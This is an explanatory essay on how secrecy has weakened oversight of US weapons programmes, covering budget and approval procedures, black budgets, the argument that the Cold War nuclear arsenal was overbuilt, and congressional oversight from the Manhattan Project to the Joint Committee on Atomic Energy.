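# Secrecy, weak oversight and overbuilding in weapons programmes, and what they suggest for governing dangerous technologies

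## How weapons programmes are approved and checked, and what secrecy hides

A weapons programme is a government's organised effort to develop, build and maintain a weapon. Almost all such programmes involve some secrecy. Democracies also expect oversight, meaning review by people outside the programme who can question, change, cut or stop it. Outsiders can only review what they can see. Several historians and analysts have argued that secret weapons programmes therefore escape oversight and become larger, more expensive or more dangerous than their purpose requires. Much of their evidence comes from nuclear weapons, though people have raised similar worries about biological weapons and, more recently, advanced AI.

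That argument is hard to judge without knowing how a government normally approves a weapon and what exactly it keeps secret. The United States is a good country in which to study both. Its defence budget is among the most transparent in the world, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending*, but it also contains tens of billions of dollars of secret spending.

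### Basic nuclear terms

The Department of Defense's *The Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020 (Revised)* (2020) defines a warhead roughly as the part of a missile or shell that holds the nuclear device or other destructive charge. American officials usually count the bombs that aircraft drop as warheads too. Yield is the energy a nuclear explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton equals a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton a million. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, which is "medium" on the handbook's scale. Yields above 500 kilotons are "very high".

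A delivery vehicle, usually a missile, carries the warhead to its target. Crews launch missiles or drop bombs from delivery platforms such as submarines and bombers. Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing a potential attacker that the response would make attacking not worthwhile. The number of warheads needed for deterrence is a matter of judgement, and people who agree on the aim have disagreed widely about the number.

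### From requirement to audit

A programme starts from a requirement, the official statement of which weapons the armed forces need and how many. In the United States the services write the requirements for most of their own weapons, and for 22 years those documents went through a joint system at the Pentagon. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to close that system within 120 days, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. In their memo, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*, they told the council of senior officers that validated the services' documents to stop, as far as the law allowed. The council now ranks the military's main operational problems instead, and a new board recommends funding for solutions to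 some of them. A service's leaders can drop a requirement, and the Secretary of Defense can refuse one. Congress has no regular vote at this stage, although it can write a requirement into law.

Nuclear warheads follow a separate route, which the Department of Defense describes in *Nuclear Weapons Council*. The Nuclear Weapons Council has six voting members, five from the defence side and the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that makes the warheads. Each year the council's staff drafts a memorandum proposing the size and make-up of the stockpile for several years ahead. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy sign it and send it to the President, who signs the accompanying directive. The council may then change the numbers within limits that the President sets, generally 10 per cent. The power to refuse a warhead requirement therefore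 rests with the President, who acts on the advice of the two departments that drew it up.

Congress created the council in the 1980s because it was worried about cost. The Department of Energy was paying for warheads that the military asked for. In 1984 most members of the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed that the Department of Defense should pay instead, so that it would consider the full cost when choosing weapons. Other senators feared that this would weaken civilian control of warhead research. The study that followed led to the council's creation.

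Research and development come next. *Defense Acquisitions* explains that the Pentagon's acquisition system has "milestones", where a programme must meet set conditions before it can continue. Officials can halt a programme at any of them. Warheads go through their own series of phases. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Minuteman III ICBM operational test launch* describes the first as a concept study, in which the two departments make an early assessment of whether the weapon would work and survive, and of the trade-offs between the warhead and its delivery system. Congress typically funds research one year at a time, so it can also end a project by declining to fund the next year.

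A weapons programme needs two kinds of law. An authorisation act establishes or continues a programme but does not release any money. The armed services committees of the House and Senate write the one for defence each year. Spending requires an appropriation, a rule that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the subject traces to Article I of the Constitution, under which "No money shall be drawn from the Treasury" without one. The armed services and appropriations committees can each recommend cutting or cancelling a programme, and either chamber can vote to do so. In November 2026 a Republican-led committee cut the Trump administration's $17 billion request for Golden Dome, a missile defence programme (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*).

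Programmes can get round this check without secrecy. Much of the money for Golden Dome was meant to come through reconciliation, a budget procedure separate from the yearly spending bills. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House subcommittee on defence appropriations, complained at a hearing in April 2026 that such funding "bypasses the annual appropriations process", through which Congress exercises oversight, according to remarks printed in The Cipher Brief. The request showed publicly where the money was going, but the appropriators still had less say over it.

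A major weapon typically enters production after a decision that the Pentagon calls Milestone C. Congress then pays for it from a different account, and generally provides the full cost of each finished item in a single year even if the work takes many, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on procurement. Congress can stop a production run by buying none the following year, but this is harder if it has agreed to a multiyear purchase, which commits the government for several years in return for a lower price. For warheads, the Nuclear Weapons Council must also certify to Congress each year that the NNSA's budget request is sufficient to meet the stockpile requirement. The certification does not cover whether the country needs that many warheads, which the President's directive has already settled.

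The last check is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress and must by law review selected weapons programmes every year. In 2026 it assessed 104 of the most expensive. GAO cannot stop a programme, and its findings matter only if legislators or officials act on them. Congress also gets a yearly report on nuclear weapons, which gives the number in the stockpile and the levels planned for the years ahead. It asked for this report because it thought that investment in the nuclear complex might allow the country to keep fewer warheads in reserve.

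### What governments hide, and from whom

A government can hide that a weapon exists, how it works, how many there are, what it costs, or how the government plans to use it. It can hide some of these and publish the rest.

The American nuclear stockpile is partly secret. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons* names the current warhead types and gives the year each entered the stockpile and the planned date of its replacement. It also gives the total number of warheads for each year from 1962 to 2017, when there were 3,822. But the presidential directive that sets the number and locations of warheads stationed abroad is classified, and so is the information needed to build a warhead. The F-117 stealth fighter was more completely secret, since the US Air Force was flying it in 1981 but did not acknowledge it until 1988.

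Different people need different information about a weapons programme. A rival who wants to copy a warhead needs the design, and one who is considering striking first needs to know where the weapons are. A legislator who wonders whether the country has bought too many needs the number, the cost and some account of what they are for, which for nuclear weapons means the war plans, but usually doesn't need the design. Publishing the size of a stockpile therefore helps a budget committee much more than it helps a bomb-maker, though it does show a rival how much there is to match.

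Programmes also differ in whom they keep secrets from. Keeping a secret from a rival usually requires keeping it from the public, since a rival can read newspapers, but governments can also hide from the public what a rival already knows. Soviet radar tracked American U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union from 1956, and the Soviet government protested in private, but most Americans learned of the flights only in 1960, when one of the planes came down. Governments have also kept weapons secret from their own legislatures. British ministers hid Chevaline, an upgrade to the country's submarine missiles, from Parliament for much of the 1970s. One part of a government can also keep secrets from another. Harry Truman learned the details of the atomic bomb project only after he became President.

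A government can keep a weapons programme secret from most of its legislature and still have it checked by cleared overseers, who are legislators or officials allowed to see secret information about it. For about thirty years after 1946, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was the main body of cleared overseers for American nuclear weapons. Cleared overseers can ask questions in private and vote on what they hear, but they cannot discuss it with outside experts or with colleagues who lack the same access.

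### Classification and special access programmes

Classification legally restricts information to people who have both a security clearance and a need to know it. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the system, civilian scientific administrators were the first to adopt the need-to-know rule, in 1940, apparently to convince the armed services that academics could keep a secret. On the wartime bomb project, the rule meant that each scientist could learn only what his or her own task required, and many of the scientists blamed the army for it. The secretary of the administrators' committee later wrote that the administrators had probably carried the rule too far.

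Most American classification rests on presidential orders, but nuclear information is classified under its own statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which named it Restricted Data. According to a Department of Energy staff guide, the act required the same special clearance for anyone who dealt with how a weapon works or how the military would use it, and soldiers changed posts too often to wait for that clearance. In 1954 Congress created a separate category for information about military use, confusingly named Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified. Information about warhead design stayed under the stricter rules, and the Department of Defense's handbook describes a further marking for documents that reveal how a warhead or its components work.

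A special access programme restricts access more tightly than ordinary classification does. The government acknowledges some of these programmes and keeps the existence of others secret. The main law on reporting them to Congress is in the U.S. Code, under *Title 10—Armed Forces*. The Pentagon may not start a special access programme until it has notified the defence committees and waited 30 days. The law also provides for yearly reports with a short description of each programme, its milestones, its cost so far and its expected cost over the next several years. For a new programme, the Pentagon must justify the designation and name any similar existing programmes, which should help a reader spot duplication.

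The Secretary of Defense may, however, leave information out of these reports, case by case, if including it would harm national security. The Secretary must then give it to the chairman and the senior minority member of each defence committee. Counting the appropriations subcommittees, that is at most twelve of Congress's 535 members. This waiver does not extend to the initial notice or the 30-day wait. An earlier act also set the duty to send the yearly reports to expire at the end of 2021, according to an editorial note in the Code. FindLaw's *Congressional oversight of special access programs* (2024) sets out nearly identical rules on notice and waivers for the NNSA's own special access programmes.

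### Black budgets

A black budget is public money spent on programmes whose purpose or amount the published accounts conceal. It is seldom a separate document. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on classified funding found $89.9 billion in lines for "classified programs" in the Pentagon's public request for 2025, or 10.6 per cent of the total. It notes that lines without that label may also contain classified funding.

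Suppose an intelligence agency wants a new satellite. A rival could learn something about the agency's plans from a budget line in its name, so the money goes into the Air Force's request under a heading that shows little more than an amount. A member of the public can add that amount to the Air Force total but cannot find out what it buys. The armed services, appropriations and intelligence committees have jurisdiction over the line and can examine what it pays for. The rest of Congress votes on the bill that contains it. Once the bill is law, the money passes through the Air Force's accounts to the agency, without the Air Force spending any of it.

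Officials call this kind of money pass-through or "non-blue" funding. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the 2027 request for the Department of the Air Force includes $52.3 billion of it. That is 13.4 per cent of the department's $391.1 billion. For 2026 the administration asked for $51.5 billion in such funding and Congress approved $48.3 billion, so legislators do cut money whose use the public cannot see.

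It is less clear how well members of Congress can judge classified spending. The Congressional Research Service says the time and access that they and their staff would need to review classified budget lines could be a problem for oversight. Pass-through money, which is counted in the Air Force's budget but goes to other agencies, also distorts the open part of the budget by making the Air Force look richer than it is. In 2018 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to move this money into accounts that belong to no single service. The Trump administration replied that the effect on national security needed further study, and the final act left the change out.

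## The claim that secrecy leads to overbuilding, and what counts as too much

If most legislators cannot see what a classified budget line buys, a weapons programme could keep growing after it has met its purpose. Critics of the American nuclear arsenal have argued that this happened during the Cold War. Different critics supply different parts of the argument, which in full runs like this:

1. Secrecy removes outside checks on a weapons programme.
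2. Without outside checks, the people who run the programme inflate its requirements.
3. Secrecy between rivals leads each of them to build against a worst-case estimate, meaning the top of the range of what the other might have.
4. Secret programmes with high stakes therefore tend towards overbuilding, which means acquiring more capability than the programme's stated purpose needs.
5. Transparency (disclosure by those who run a programme) and verification (checking by another party) reduce this tendency.

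The argument involves two kinds of secrecy, between rival states and within a government, and either can lead to overbuilding without the other. A government can overbuild because it cannot see what its rival has, even if it tells its own legislature everything. It can also overbuild when it knows its rival's forces well, because nobody at home is in a position to object.

### Who holds which parts

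Stephen Schwartz, who edited *Atomic Audit* (1998), a Brookings study of what the United States had spent on nuclear weapons, was mainly concerned with the loss of domestic checks. He wrote in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (1998) that in more than half a century Congress had ended nuclear weapons programmes only a handful of times and had never held a hearing, debate or vote on the cost or scale of the whole effort. He contrasted this with welfare and farm subsidies, whose costs are public and whose failures lead to regular calls for cuts. He also argued that target lists stayed longer than the stockpile could cover largely because target planning was secret. He proposed a yearly account of all nuclear spending, an independent review of the war plan and more declassification.

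Schwartz also describes problems other than secrecy. The government had never tried to add up all its nuclear costs, so in many cases there was no total to hide. He calls Congress "less than diligent", and legislators can neglect public information as easily as secret information. His book covers secrecy and congressional oversight in separate chapters.

In 1997 the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, made a more general case. Its *Overview* argues that secrecy limits "input, review, and criticism" and so lets officials avoid scrutiny that might challenge their long-held beliefs. It adds that some officials use secrecy to gain power within the government. The commission studied classification in general, so its report supports the claim that secrecy removes checks on officials but is not evidence that any arsenal was too large.

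In his *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan gave the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 as an example. American officials planned it in secret and hoped it would set off a Cuban uprising against Fidel Castro. A year earlier, the researcher Lloyd Free had surveyed a thousand Cubans and found overwhelming support for Castro. His results were public and US agencies had received them, but the planners gave them little weight. Moynihan suspected that officials would have paid more attention if the survey had been classified.

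The commission wanted to keep some secrecy. It praised Lockheed's secret development of spy planes, and it proposed a law allowing officials to classify information only where they could demonstrate a need. Its vice chairman, Combest, was less sure that the government could have both more openness and better protection. He wrote in his *Vice Chairman's Foreword* that the two aims in the commission's title in some respects "actually conflict".

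Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, a think tank, from 1959. His account mostly supports the claims about inflated requirements and worst-case estimates. In an interview, *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he accused Air Force intelligence of exaggerating the Soviet missile force because a strong enemy justified a bigger budget. He said that the Air Force's highest levels knew from satellites that the Soviet Union had almost no intercontinental missiles, but did not tell RAND. If so, a worst-case estimate lasted partly because Americans kept secrets from one another.

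Moynihan came to a similar view in a later book. According to *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he wrote that the secrecy system "prevented American government from accurately assessing the enemy".

Ellsberg does not treat secrecy as a necessary cause of overbuilding. He told interviewers that military spending brings profits, jobs and political donations, and that the profit motive "alone is enough, actually, to ensure that these weapons get made". Norris (2018), in *Daniel Ellsberg's Essential Truths About Our Nuclear Age*, lists rivalry between the armed services, competition between design laboratories and improvements in technology among the reasons the arsenal grew, and these too can operate without secrecy.

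Another explanation for overbuilding is ordinary lack of foresight. Rosenberg (1998), in *A Historian's Assessment of Atomic Audit*, points to Harry Truman's 1952 decision to expand the production plants, which gave the United States enough capacity to build some 30,000 warheads by the 1960s without another plant. Truman did not know how small and efficient warheads would become. An outside reviewer with full access to the plans would probably not have foreseen this either.

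Secrecy may not fully explain why rivals build weapons against each other. In interviews described by History News Network, former Soviet officials said their country had sought superiority in intercontinental missiles because they believed the United States was trying to keep its lead. An accurate count of American missiles might not have changed that belief, because it was about American intentions.

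Some people who accept the critics' account of the problem have still doubted that the proposed reforms would solve it. In *Nuclear Reckoning* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999), Mendelsohn admired Schwartz's book but thought an annual report and more congressional oversight might not consistently help, since Congress had backed missile defence despite its high price. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a Physics Today review of a history of nuclear secrecy, notes that after the Cold War activists won important disclosures about radiation experiments and environmental damage, but concludes that such reforms had only a limited effect on the nuclear system.

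### Overbuilding, cost overruns and waste

Suppose a government needs 100 missiles and expects to pay $10 million for each. If it buys 100 and pays $20 million each, it has a cost overrun. If it buys 300 at the expected $10 million, it has overbuilt without any overrun. An auditor can find an overrun by comparing the estimate with the bill, but to find overbuilding the auditor must also know what the missiles are for.

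Waste is a broader term than overbuilding and covers any spending that brings little or no benefit. The United States spent more than $7 billion on a nuclear-powered aircraft and never produced a workable design. That money was wasted, but the programme was not a case of overbuilding because it produced no surplus aircraft.

Schwartz and his colleagues estimated that American nuclear weapons cost nearly $5.5 trillion from 1940 to 1996, in 1996 dollars. Future costs of dismantling warheads and dealing with nuclear waste bring this to about $5.8 trillion. The total covers research, building, delivery vehicles, targeting and control, defence against nuclear attack, dismantlement, environmental clean-up, compensation for victims and the protection of secrets. The explosives were fairly cheap, and 86 per cent of the money went on delivery vehicles, defences, and systems for targeting and control.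 According to Mendelsohn's review, nuclear weapons accounted for roughly 29 per cent of all military spending in the period.

A large part of the total depends on an assumption about the many ships, aircraft and army units that could fight with or without nuclear weapons. The project attributed 15 per cent of the cost of these general-purpose forces from 1946 onwards to nuclear weapons, which came to $1.2 trillion. A 20 per cent share would add another $400 billion. Schwartz calls this the biggest unknown in the study, and he suspected that the true share for the 1950s and 1960s was much higher.

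The total says nothing by itself about overbuilding, because a country could in principle spend $5.5 trillion on exactly the force that it needed. To find out whether it bought too much, one can ask four questions:

- Did it acquire more than its stated purpose required?
- Did it acquire more than the rival's real force, as later evidence revealed it, would have justified?
- Did the builders themselves later conclude that they had made too much?
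- Could they have achieved the same end more cheaply?

### How much was enough?

Schwartz's best-known evidence addresses the first question. He takes deterrence as the arsenal's purpose and compares its size with what three senior figures thought deterrence required: Admiral Arleigh Burke, then head of the Navy; General Maxwell Taylor, who had recently retired as head of the Army; and Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense.

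| Who, and when | What he thought would be enough | What the United States had |
|---|---|---|
| Burke, 1957 | 720 warheads on submarines | Almost six times as many warheads deployed |
| Taylor, 1960 | "A few hundred missiles" | Some 7,000 strategic weapons |
| McNamara, 1964 | The equivalent of 400 megatons | Almost 17,000 megatons |

Burke's figure of 720 warheads already included spares in case an enemy destroyed some first. According to Brookings' *How Much Was Enough?*, he believed that 232 warheads could destroy the Soviet Union. He wanted 45 submarines with 16 missiles each. The 29 submarines he planned to keep at sea would have carried 464 warheads, twice the number he thought necessary.

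McNamara's figure is harder to compare with the stockpile because he was counting equivalent megatons. These adjust for the fact that one large explosion devastates a smaller area than several small ones with the same total yield. The usual formula raises a weapon's yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds, so an eight-megaton bomb counts as four equivalent megatons and a 125-kiloton warhead as a quarter of one. The figure of 17,000 is in ordinary megatons and includes battlefield weapons, so dividing it by McNamara's figure does not show that the country had 42 times what he thought sufficient. But even if the whole stockpile had consisted of 25-megaton bombs, the largest that the United States ever deployed, it would still have come to about 5,800 equivalent megatons, more than fourteen times his figure.

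Burke and Taylor both had a stake in the question. The Navy would operate the submarines Burke was recommending, and both men's services were competing with the Air Force for money. Schwartz himself says that the Air Force and Navy built weapons to a considerable extent to deny each other a budget advantage. This rivalry gave admirals a reason to say that a few hundred warheads on submarines were enough, and Air Force generals a reason to disagree.

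### Deterrence has no fixed number

The main objection to these comparisons is that they assume a particular kind of deterrence. Schwartz concedes that deterrence has never had "a fixed numerical goal or endpoint". Informed people still disagreed about the number after the Cold War. Brookings records that Harold Brown, a former Secretary of Defense, argued in 1990 for 1,000 warheads, while Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the Air Force, co-wrote a report proposing about 5,000. In 1995 the National Security Council suggested 2,500, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected that figure.

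Much of the disagreement comes from strategy. A government may plan to deter attack by threatening the rival's cities. To be able to destroy 200 cities with one warhead each, 200 warheads must reach their targets. Or it may plan to destroy the rival's forces, a strategy called counterforce, hoping to limit the damage to itself and its allies if war comes.

Counterforce needs far more weapons than threatening cities does. Suppose the rival has 1,000 missiles in separate silos and each attacking warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target. One warhead per silo leaves about 300 missiles, which could still devastate a country. Two per silo leave about 90, and three per silo, or 3,000 warheads in all, leave about 27. The attacker also needs two or three more warheads for each silo the rival adds. Critics who compare such a force with the number needed to threaten cities are judging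 it by a purpose its planners did not have.

Ellsberg replies that limiting damage in this way was a delusion. Even one or two surviving Soviet submarines could have destroyed American society, and smoke from burning cities would have ruined harvests around the world. This is a serious criticism of the strategy, because it implies that no number of warheads could have achieved its purpose. But it does not identify a point at which the United States had too many warheads for that purpose.

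Comparing an arsenal with its stated purpose is therefore useful only if someone outside the programme has defined that purpose precisely before anyone counts the weapons. Otherwise the programme's managers can widen the purpose to fit what they have built. Norris complains that officials justified the arsenal's growth with "an expansive definition of deterrence". Some weapons, however, would be excessive under any strategy. Schwartz says that planners sometimes aimed dozens of warheads at installations that a single warhead could have destroyed.

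Comparing an arsenal with the rival's real force is a better measure of overbuilding, and it matters most for a counterforce strategy, which targets the rival's weapons. According to Ellsberg, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles in 1961 and the Soviet Union had four. These figures do not show how many American weapons were too many, because the Soviet Union also had bombers and shorter-range missiles that threatened Europe. Using the real Soviet force as the standard also means judging planners by what they learned later.

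Air defence is a clearer case of overbuilding. The United States spent more than $400 billion on it. According to Schwartz, much of that was spent after officials had established that Soviet bombers posed no large-scale threat. But a worst-case estimate cannot explain spending that continued once officials were no longer uncertain about the threat.

The objection hardly weakens the builders' own later judgement, which does not depend on any theory of deterrence. During the Korean War the US government greatly expanded its production of highly enriched uranium, an explosive material for warheads. It stopped production in 1964 because it had a huge surplus, much of which it still had in 1998. The Cold War was still under way in 1964, so this decision is stronger evidence of overbuilding than the Army's decision to give up its last nuclear weapons in 1991, when the Soviet threat was disappearing.

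Asking about cheaper alternatives also avoids the objection, because the purpose stays the same and only the means change. The answer does not always support the critics. Mendelsohn argues that the United States and its allies would have spent considerably more to counter the Soviet Union with conventional forces alone. The evidence on the Army's battlefield nuclear weapons, however, does support the critics. War games showed that using them against an enemy that also had nuclear weapons would cost more than fighting conventionally, since a single explosion could kill or injure thousands of soldiers and the Army would need large reserves and a bigger medical corps. The Army had not considered such an enemy when it first proposed the weapons.

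## How secrecy weakened control of the US nuclear programme

An outsider reviewing the Army's plans might have asked early on what losses to expect from using battlefield nuclear weapons against an enemy that also had them. Few outsiders were in a position to ask such questions during the Cold War. The practice of keeping them out began with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

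### Paying for the first bombs

The project had cost about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme. Its managers first used money that Congress had approved for other purposes, such as the work of the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 they feared that Germany might be moving faster, and they needed more money than they could divert.

In Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson explains how officials got money for the project from Congress. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the government's chief wartime scientist, Vannevar Bush, met privately with a few leaders of each chamber. One senator was telephoned an hour beforehand and told not to let even his staff know where he was going. The officials asked for $800 million and asked the leaders to discourage questions about it.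 The money went into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson read the debates in both chambers and found nobody who questioned the item.

She counts seven or eight lawmakers who knew what the money was for. In their 1961 study of congressional control of atomic energy, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal mention only four, the chairmen of the appropriations and military affairs committees. Either figure is less than 2 per cent of Congress.

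Many other members of Congress knew something was going on. The project employed about 120,000 people, and their representatives heard rumours of waste and expensive housing. The Under Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, wrote in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that members were growing restless because they could get no official information. That February he had asked a House subcommittee to let him move more money into the "expediting production" account. He told the subcommittee that the project was extremely secret, that the President had ordered it and that it was vital to winning the war. When they asked about the cost, he said the department had spent $1.2 billion. He refused to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

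Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee, was more persistent. He inspected military sites at his own expense, and he had tried to visit the project in 1944, but Patterson talked him out of it. In February 1945 he told Patterson he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson described the project in general terms and said he did not know its nature himself. Two of Engel's colleagues suggested showing him roughly how much had been spent on land, roads, housing and factories. Patterson recommended this because he believed it would "satisfy him for the time being".

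Those figures might have helped Engel find an overpriced road, but they could not have helped him judge whether the country should be building the factories at all.

A Senate committee on wartime waste, chaired by Harry Truman, also tried to visit the project's site in Washington State, but the War Department refused. Truman did not always push hard, and when Stimson told him that one plant had a secret purpose, he replied that he did not need to hear any more. Engel and a few colleagues finally toured the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, after Truman became President and approved the trip. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, later wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson advises some caution about Groves's recollections.

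Secrecy removed a check on the nuclear programme, because almost nobody in Congress knew enough to judge the spending on its merits. It is less clear whether a better-informed Congress would have refused the money. Roebke (2021), in *To the Grave*, a review of a history of nuclear secrecy, thinks it would never have voted so much for an untested weapon. But legislators were approving enormous sums with little argument during the Second World War, and the few who did learn about the bomb agreed to fund it.

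### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

After the war, Congress wanted permanent oversight of the programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of making warheads and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to monitor it. Senator Arthur Vandenberg had said that neither this committee nor the military's liaison committee should ever meet "a single closed door", according to the 1978 *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). The act required the commission to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed" about its activities.

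The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes how the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy worked. Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to it. Because its members came from both chambers, it could send the House and the Senate identical bills, and if the chambers still passed different versions, its own members negotiated the compromise. It had about 20 staff when the law allowed most committees ten. In 1954 Congress required the Department of Defense, too, to keep the committee informed, and gave the committee the power to classify information it produced itself.

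The Joint Committee also had access to nuclear secrets that no other committee could get. In a public report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission (1948) said it had left out several important matters for security reasons and was discussing them with the Joint Committee instead. Senator Stuart Symington sat on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years, but until he joined the Joint Committee in 1971, he did not know how many nuclear weapons the military had, where they were or how the Pentagon bought them.

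Green and Rosenthal suggest that the new committee may have been modelled on the wartime arrangement, in which a handful of chairmen had shown that they could approve the money and keep the secret. The committee was larger and had legal rights, staff and time. Little had changed for other members of Congress, who usually followed the committee when it was united, even against strong opposition from the administration.

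### "Sight unseen"

For several years the committee's members did not know how many bombs the country had. Brien McMahon, the Connecticut senator who had sponsored the 1946 act, became chairman in January 1949. That month, in *Address by Senator Brien McMahon Before the Economic Club of Detroit* (McMahon, 1949), he said that Congress had bought its atomic defences "sight unseen" and admitted that he did not know how many bombs there were or how fast the number was growing.

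McMahon was asking only about the number of bombs, and wanted to keep their design secret. He pointed out that newspapers had already printed how many B-36 bombers the country was building. He argued that without the number of bombs, Congress could not judge how large an army or air force the country needed, or whether to raise taxes to pay for them. He compared the country to a general training troops without knowing how much ammunition they would get.

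McMahon also considered telling only the committee. He doubted that this would help much, because members could not use what they had learned when they reported to Congress. Of Michigan's two senators, Vandenberg was on the committee and Homer Ferguson was not. McMahon asked whether Ferguson could properly vote on taxes or the size of the armed forces purely on Vandenberg's word.

McMahon said that he had not decided whether the size of the stockpile should be published. He took seriously the arguments that a published number would show rivals how much money and labour they would need to compete, and that an enemy would find a known arsenal easier to face than an unknown one. On the other hand, a government that underestimated the American stockpile might start a war by mistake. The US government did not officially reveal the current size of the arsenal until May 2010, according to the Federation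 of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*.

In the speech, McMahon wondered aloud whether the committee's members should ask for the number, because each person who knew it made a leak more likely. The speech was therefore not simply a complaint that officials were hiding the number from them. Schwartz, in *Unaccountable*, writes that McMahon "finally permitted" the commission to brief him on the stockpile on 19 September 1951. The wording suggests that McMahon himself had been putting off being told, at least by the commission.

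The committee asked the Department of Defense for the numbers, types and locations of the country's nuclear weapons, but George Marshall, then Secretary of Defense, refused, saying that disclosure would endanger a country at war. Roebke found the transcript of a closed meeting the committee held afterwards, in May 1951. The government had partly declassified the transcript forty years after the meeting. The members decided to press Marshall again, and they spent part of the meeting discussing how many guards their vault needed.

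Roebke says that the committee had a legal right to the figures. That right was clearer against the commission than against Marshall, however, because Congress did not require his department to keep the committee informed until 1954. Because both Marshall and McMahon, the committee's chairman, were cautious, McMahon still lacked the basic facts five years after the committee was created.

### The total that nobody added up

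Congress also had no total for what nuclear weapons cost. Even some commissioners, who ran the programme and had clearance, had trouble tracking its finances. When the commission took over from the Army in 1947, its first chairman, David Lilienthal, complained that the Army had left no books showing the Manhattan Project's costs. In 1952 another commissioner, Keith Glennan, told his colleagues that they were spending over $100 million a month and that he was "continuously at sea" about their budgets.

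The commission's accounts covered warheads but not the aircraft, missiles and crews that would deliver them. In 1950, McMahon was worried that the country was spending too little on atomic weapons. His staff, counting only the commission's budget, calculated that three cents of each military dollar went on atomic bombs. The armed forces were spending another quarter to a third of the defence budget on nuclear weapons, at least eight times the staff's figure.

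The Air Force tried to compile the missing costs to prove McMahon wrong. It struggled to separate nuclear spending from the rest, since the same aircraft and bases often served both nuclear and conventional war, and its officials called the task "inherently impossible". The services abandoned the exercise once the figures they had collected convinced the Joint Committee that they were not neglecting atomic weapons. Nobody with the power to insist on an answer was asking whether they spent too much on them.

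Robert McNamara reorganised the defence budget in 1961 and created a category for strategic forces. This category left out battlefield nuclear weapons and much of the cost of research, intelligence and communications. In May 1962 President John F. Kennedy asked for a procedure for adding the cost of warheads to the cost of delivering them. According to Schwartz, officials never produced one, and there was still no comprehensive total when he wrote in about 2011.

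Secrecy cannot be the main reason for this, because even Kennedy, who had access to everything, could not get the figure. The costs were spread across two departments and overlapped with conventional spending, and officials had little incentive to untangle them. Secrecy did make it harder for anyone outside the government to add up the costs. In 1950 Representative Francis Case complained that the commission hid behind "the aura of a scientific subject" and got its money with vaguer estimates than any other agency. When Schwartz and his colleagues estimated the costs in the 1990s, they relied heavily on a previously classified Pentagon cost database.

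Schwartz complains that Congress never debated or voted on the cost and scale of the whole nuclear effort. Legislators examined individual missiles and bombers, sometimes in minute detail. But they never examined the belief behind much of the 1950s expansion, that nuclear weapons were a cheap substitute for soldiers, even though the Army's war games had given them a reason to doubt it. In 1957 Representative Errett Scrivner asked for someone, perhaps an outsider, to work out whether a missile, bomber, carrier or submarine was the cheapest way to deliver a megaton bomb. He could ask this publicly, but the government didn't have the accounts needed to answer him.

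### Overseers who wanted more

The legislators who knew the programme's secrets mostly urged it on, which is not what one would expect if secrecy had allowed it to grow too large. From late 1949, according to Green and Rosenthal, the Joint Committee pushed a willing but cautious commission to expand. The political scientist H. L. Nieburg reported that people credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. Truman made that decision, so the committee's part was to press him towards it.

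In September 1951 McMahon proposed that the United States go "all-out" in making atomic weapons. He told the Senate that within three years the country could mass-produce bombs for less than the price of a heavy tank each, as Time's *Cut-Rate Defense* reported, and could then safely cut its conventional forces. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, records that Congress and the military had both been demanding more production that summer.

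McMahon made his proposal on 18 September, the day before the commission first briefed him on the stockpile. In a 1949 speech he had argued that nobody could judge the country's defences without knowing how many bombs it had. By that standard, he could not yet say that it needed more. There is little sign that the briefing would have changed his mind. He thought bombs were a bargain, and his worry in 1949 had been about what the Army and Navy were asking for. He gave a copy of the speech to an FBI official, who noted that McMahon thought the country was pouring money "down a rat hole".

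Green and Rosenthal concluded that the country would almost certainly have invested substantially less in atomic energy if ordinary committees had been in charge, and thought that its technology would have been considerably less advanced. This is a guess about what would have happened, and it covers civil reactors as well as weapons. It also cannot explain most of the spending on the nuclear arsenal, because bombers and missiles cost far more than warheads and came mainly under the ordinary defence committees. Still, it counts against the idea that giving a few legislators full access will restrain a secret programme.

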